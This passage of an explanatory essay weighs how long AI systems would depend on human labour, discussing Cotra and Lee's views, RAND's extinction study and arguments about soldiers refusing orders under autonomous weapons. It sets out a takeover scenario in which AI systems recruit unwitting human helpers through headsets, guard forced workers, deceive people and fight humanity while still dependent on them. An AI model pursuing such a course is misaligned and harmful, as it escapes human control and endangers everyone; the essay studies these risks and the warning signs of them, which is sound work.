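Chip plants at least have rich owners who want to automate them, but Collier asked about the thousands of less profitable businesses that supply the plants. Someone has to cut timber, climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. These jobs are also scattered, and Lee pointed out that if a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there when the machinery jams.

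Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this kind of work. She compares it with office work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but AI systems then learned to write, code and answer questions at about the same time because companies trained them on a broad range of material. Physical work might follow the same pattern.

Lee instead expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire people for the rest. A machine bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and it can do nearly all of a job if a person brings it a box of parts. This arrangement seems likely to last as long as people are willing to do the remaining work cheaply. An economy could then grow a great deal without ever becoming self-sufficient, because nobody would have much reason to automate the last 1%.

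AI systems planning to do without people would have to buy robots that made no commercial sense, so an unexplained order for machines to replace the last workers at a mine could be a warning sign.

### What would change their minds

Both would watch humanoid robots over the next two or three years. Lee would look at how many there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He would take a rapid rise in their number as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still hard to replace.

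Cotra wouldn't draw that conclusion, because specialised machines could also take over the work. She would like to see a graph of how robot hands are improving, and to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle would be cost, which tends to fall as production grows. If general-purpose robotics made no progress in the next couple of years, she would push back her forecast for robots.

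Above all, she wants someone to map the whole system that produces AI and count the people it needs. She guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. A yearly count would be more useful than any forecast, because it would show whether the number was falling towards zero or levelling off at Lee's last 1%. Counting would be difficult because some workers, such as those who maintain power lines, keep data centres running along with everything else.

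### Machines with human helpers

AI systems could still need some human workers, but far fewer than they do now. Cotra asked Lee about a population of AI systems served by a thousand people in unskilled jobs. These people would wear cameras and earpieces, and they wouldn't need to be experts because the AI would tell them what to do.

Lee thought something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost. But he thought it would need tens of millions of people, because of the mines and telephone poles. He was unsure of the figure and later said it might be from millions to hundreds of millions. Cotra thought millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers. The difference matters because a few thousand people could live in one guarded town, while tens of millions would be spread across most of the world.

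Even 20 million workers would be only about 0.25% of the world's population. Being needed would protect those workers and the people who fed and looked after them, but it would do little to protect everyone else.

Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with such an arrangement. Many would probably accept it for a wage, though, especially if they didn't know who was giving the orders. A technician who gets instructions through a headset and is paid on time has little reason to ask who owns the company. Recruiting would be harder in an open war, when people would know what they were working for and others might treat them as traitors.

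Forced workers can sabotage a machine or work badly, and an AI that relied on their skill might not notice until something broke. Cameras would make this riskier for the workers. The AI would also need enough armed machines to guard its workers at thousands of sites, and those machines would need maintenance too, so a few willing helpers would probably be more useful than many prisoners. Cotra worries most about the point at which AI systems need only hundreds or thousands of people, because a few defectors could then be enough.

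### How long people would have leverage

A state that fights with machines can pay its workers, conscript them or appeal to their patriotism, and it can buy parts from other countries. It therefore has little trouble recharging an armed robot every two days.

AI systems acting alone couldn't survive without somebody to do that chore. Some shortages would affect them sooner than others. A data centre without electricity stops as soon as its backup supply runs out. Chips can run for years, so losing the chip plants would stop the AI population from growing long before it kept the existing systems from fighting. Shortages of batteries and robot joints would probably take effect somewhere in between.

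People could use this dependence by refusing to work or by cutting the power. But they need electricity too, for water pumps, hospitals and food storage. A general shutdown might hurt a city within days, while AI systems with their own generators carried on. Cutting off particular data centres would be much better, if people knew which ones and could reach the switches.

RAND researchers considered this dependence when they studied whether AI could wipe out humanity. According to The Sociable, they concluded that an AI would need to have that goal, control key physical systems, be able to survive without human maintainers, and be able to persuade or deceive people. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem more real to him than doom from AI.

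Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI could take as long as it liked to replace its human workers, because once people had lost control, they would probably not get it back. This assumes the hardest part, that the AI would keep control through the years when it still needed people. But it shows that an AI's initial need for workers wouldn't protect people for ever.

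Cotra argues that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. But they might be able to take control of the world earlier and keep it while people still did essential physical work. Machines could therefore win a war against people while still depending on them to survive.

### Soldiers who refuse

Soldiers, like workers, can refuse orders. Human Rights Watch (2012) lists leaders who failed to take or keep power because their troops wouldn't fire on the public: the organisers of the 1991 Soviet coup, Slobodan Milosevic in Serbia, Hosni Mubarak in Egypt and Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali in Tunisia. It warns that autonomous weapons would give a dictator an army that never refuses an order.

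*Near-Term Risk* (2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same argument while accepting that soldiers can be talked into terrible things. A would-be tyrant still has to persuade them, which takes time and may fail, whereas obedient drones would need no persuading.

Today's drones still have crews. If a strike takes three to six people, a ruler who orders a thousand strikes on his own cities needs the cooperation of thousands. Automation that cuts the cost of a drone force by reducing its crews also reduces the number of people who could stop such strikes. Mechanics and loaders could still refuse, but they may be far from the target and not know what it is.

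### Is refusal a strong check?

*On AI Weapons*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by the user kbog, finds "only weak overall reason" to think that autonomous weapons would make revolutions harder. The essay concedes that soldiers or police who turned against their governments helped bring change in Sudan, Armenia and Bolivia in 2018 and 2019. But rebels could get AI too, and research on past counterinsurgencies found that mechanised forces tend to turn the population against them. An automated army might also have fewer people to spare for guarding the presidential palace against a crowd, a job that the crew of an ordinary gun can do but an automatic air-defence gun cannot.

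The essay also argues that the people who carried out the worst mass killings of the 20th century were unlikely to object to their orders, so replacing them with machines would have changed little. Using machines might have prevented some suffering, since soldiers often commit rape and other cruelties that nobody ordered. A commenter on *Near-Term Risk* adds that a drone's orders and decisions can be logged, which could make it easier to identify who was responsible, but a government planning a massacre would have a strong reason to delete the logs.

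The two sides are mostly talking about different events. Soldiers seem most likely to refuse to fire when the crowd looks like their own families and the government already seems to be losing, and much less likely when they have learned to see the victims as an enemy. Human Rights Watch's list shows that refusal can bring down a government, but not how often it does, because it leaves out the times when troops did fire, as Chinese soldiers did in Beijing in 1989.

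Rulers have long used outsiders as guards because they didn't trust their own people to obey. *The Deepest Check to Despotism* (2014), a blog post, mentions the Swiss Guards of the French kings, the Varangian Guard in Byzantium and the Ottoman Janissaries. Outsiders weren't always safe either, and Janissaries overthrew several sultans. A machine guard with secure software would remove the danger of guards turning on their ruler, which even careful selection of human guards never did.

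So refusal is an unreliable check, but losing it would still matter, most in countries where courts and elections are already weak. *On AI Weapons* accepts that there is a small but serious risk of extreme autocracy, and says people should worry less about accidents and more about who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle.

Its author would support a rule that autonomous weapons must refuse to target their own country's people. Armies would probably resist any such rule. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* argues that armies want machines that carry out their intentions, and that even governments that expect soldiers to refuse illegal orders would probably balk at weapons that could refuse them. Armies would have some reason to resist, given Shulman's fear of an automated army that stops obeying. A narrow rule about targets would be safer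 than a general ability to disobey, but whoever controlled the software could delete the rule, whereas a ruler whose soldiers refuse to fire has to find other soldiers.
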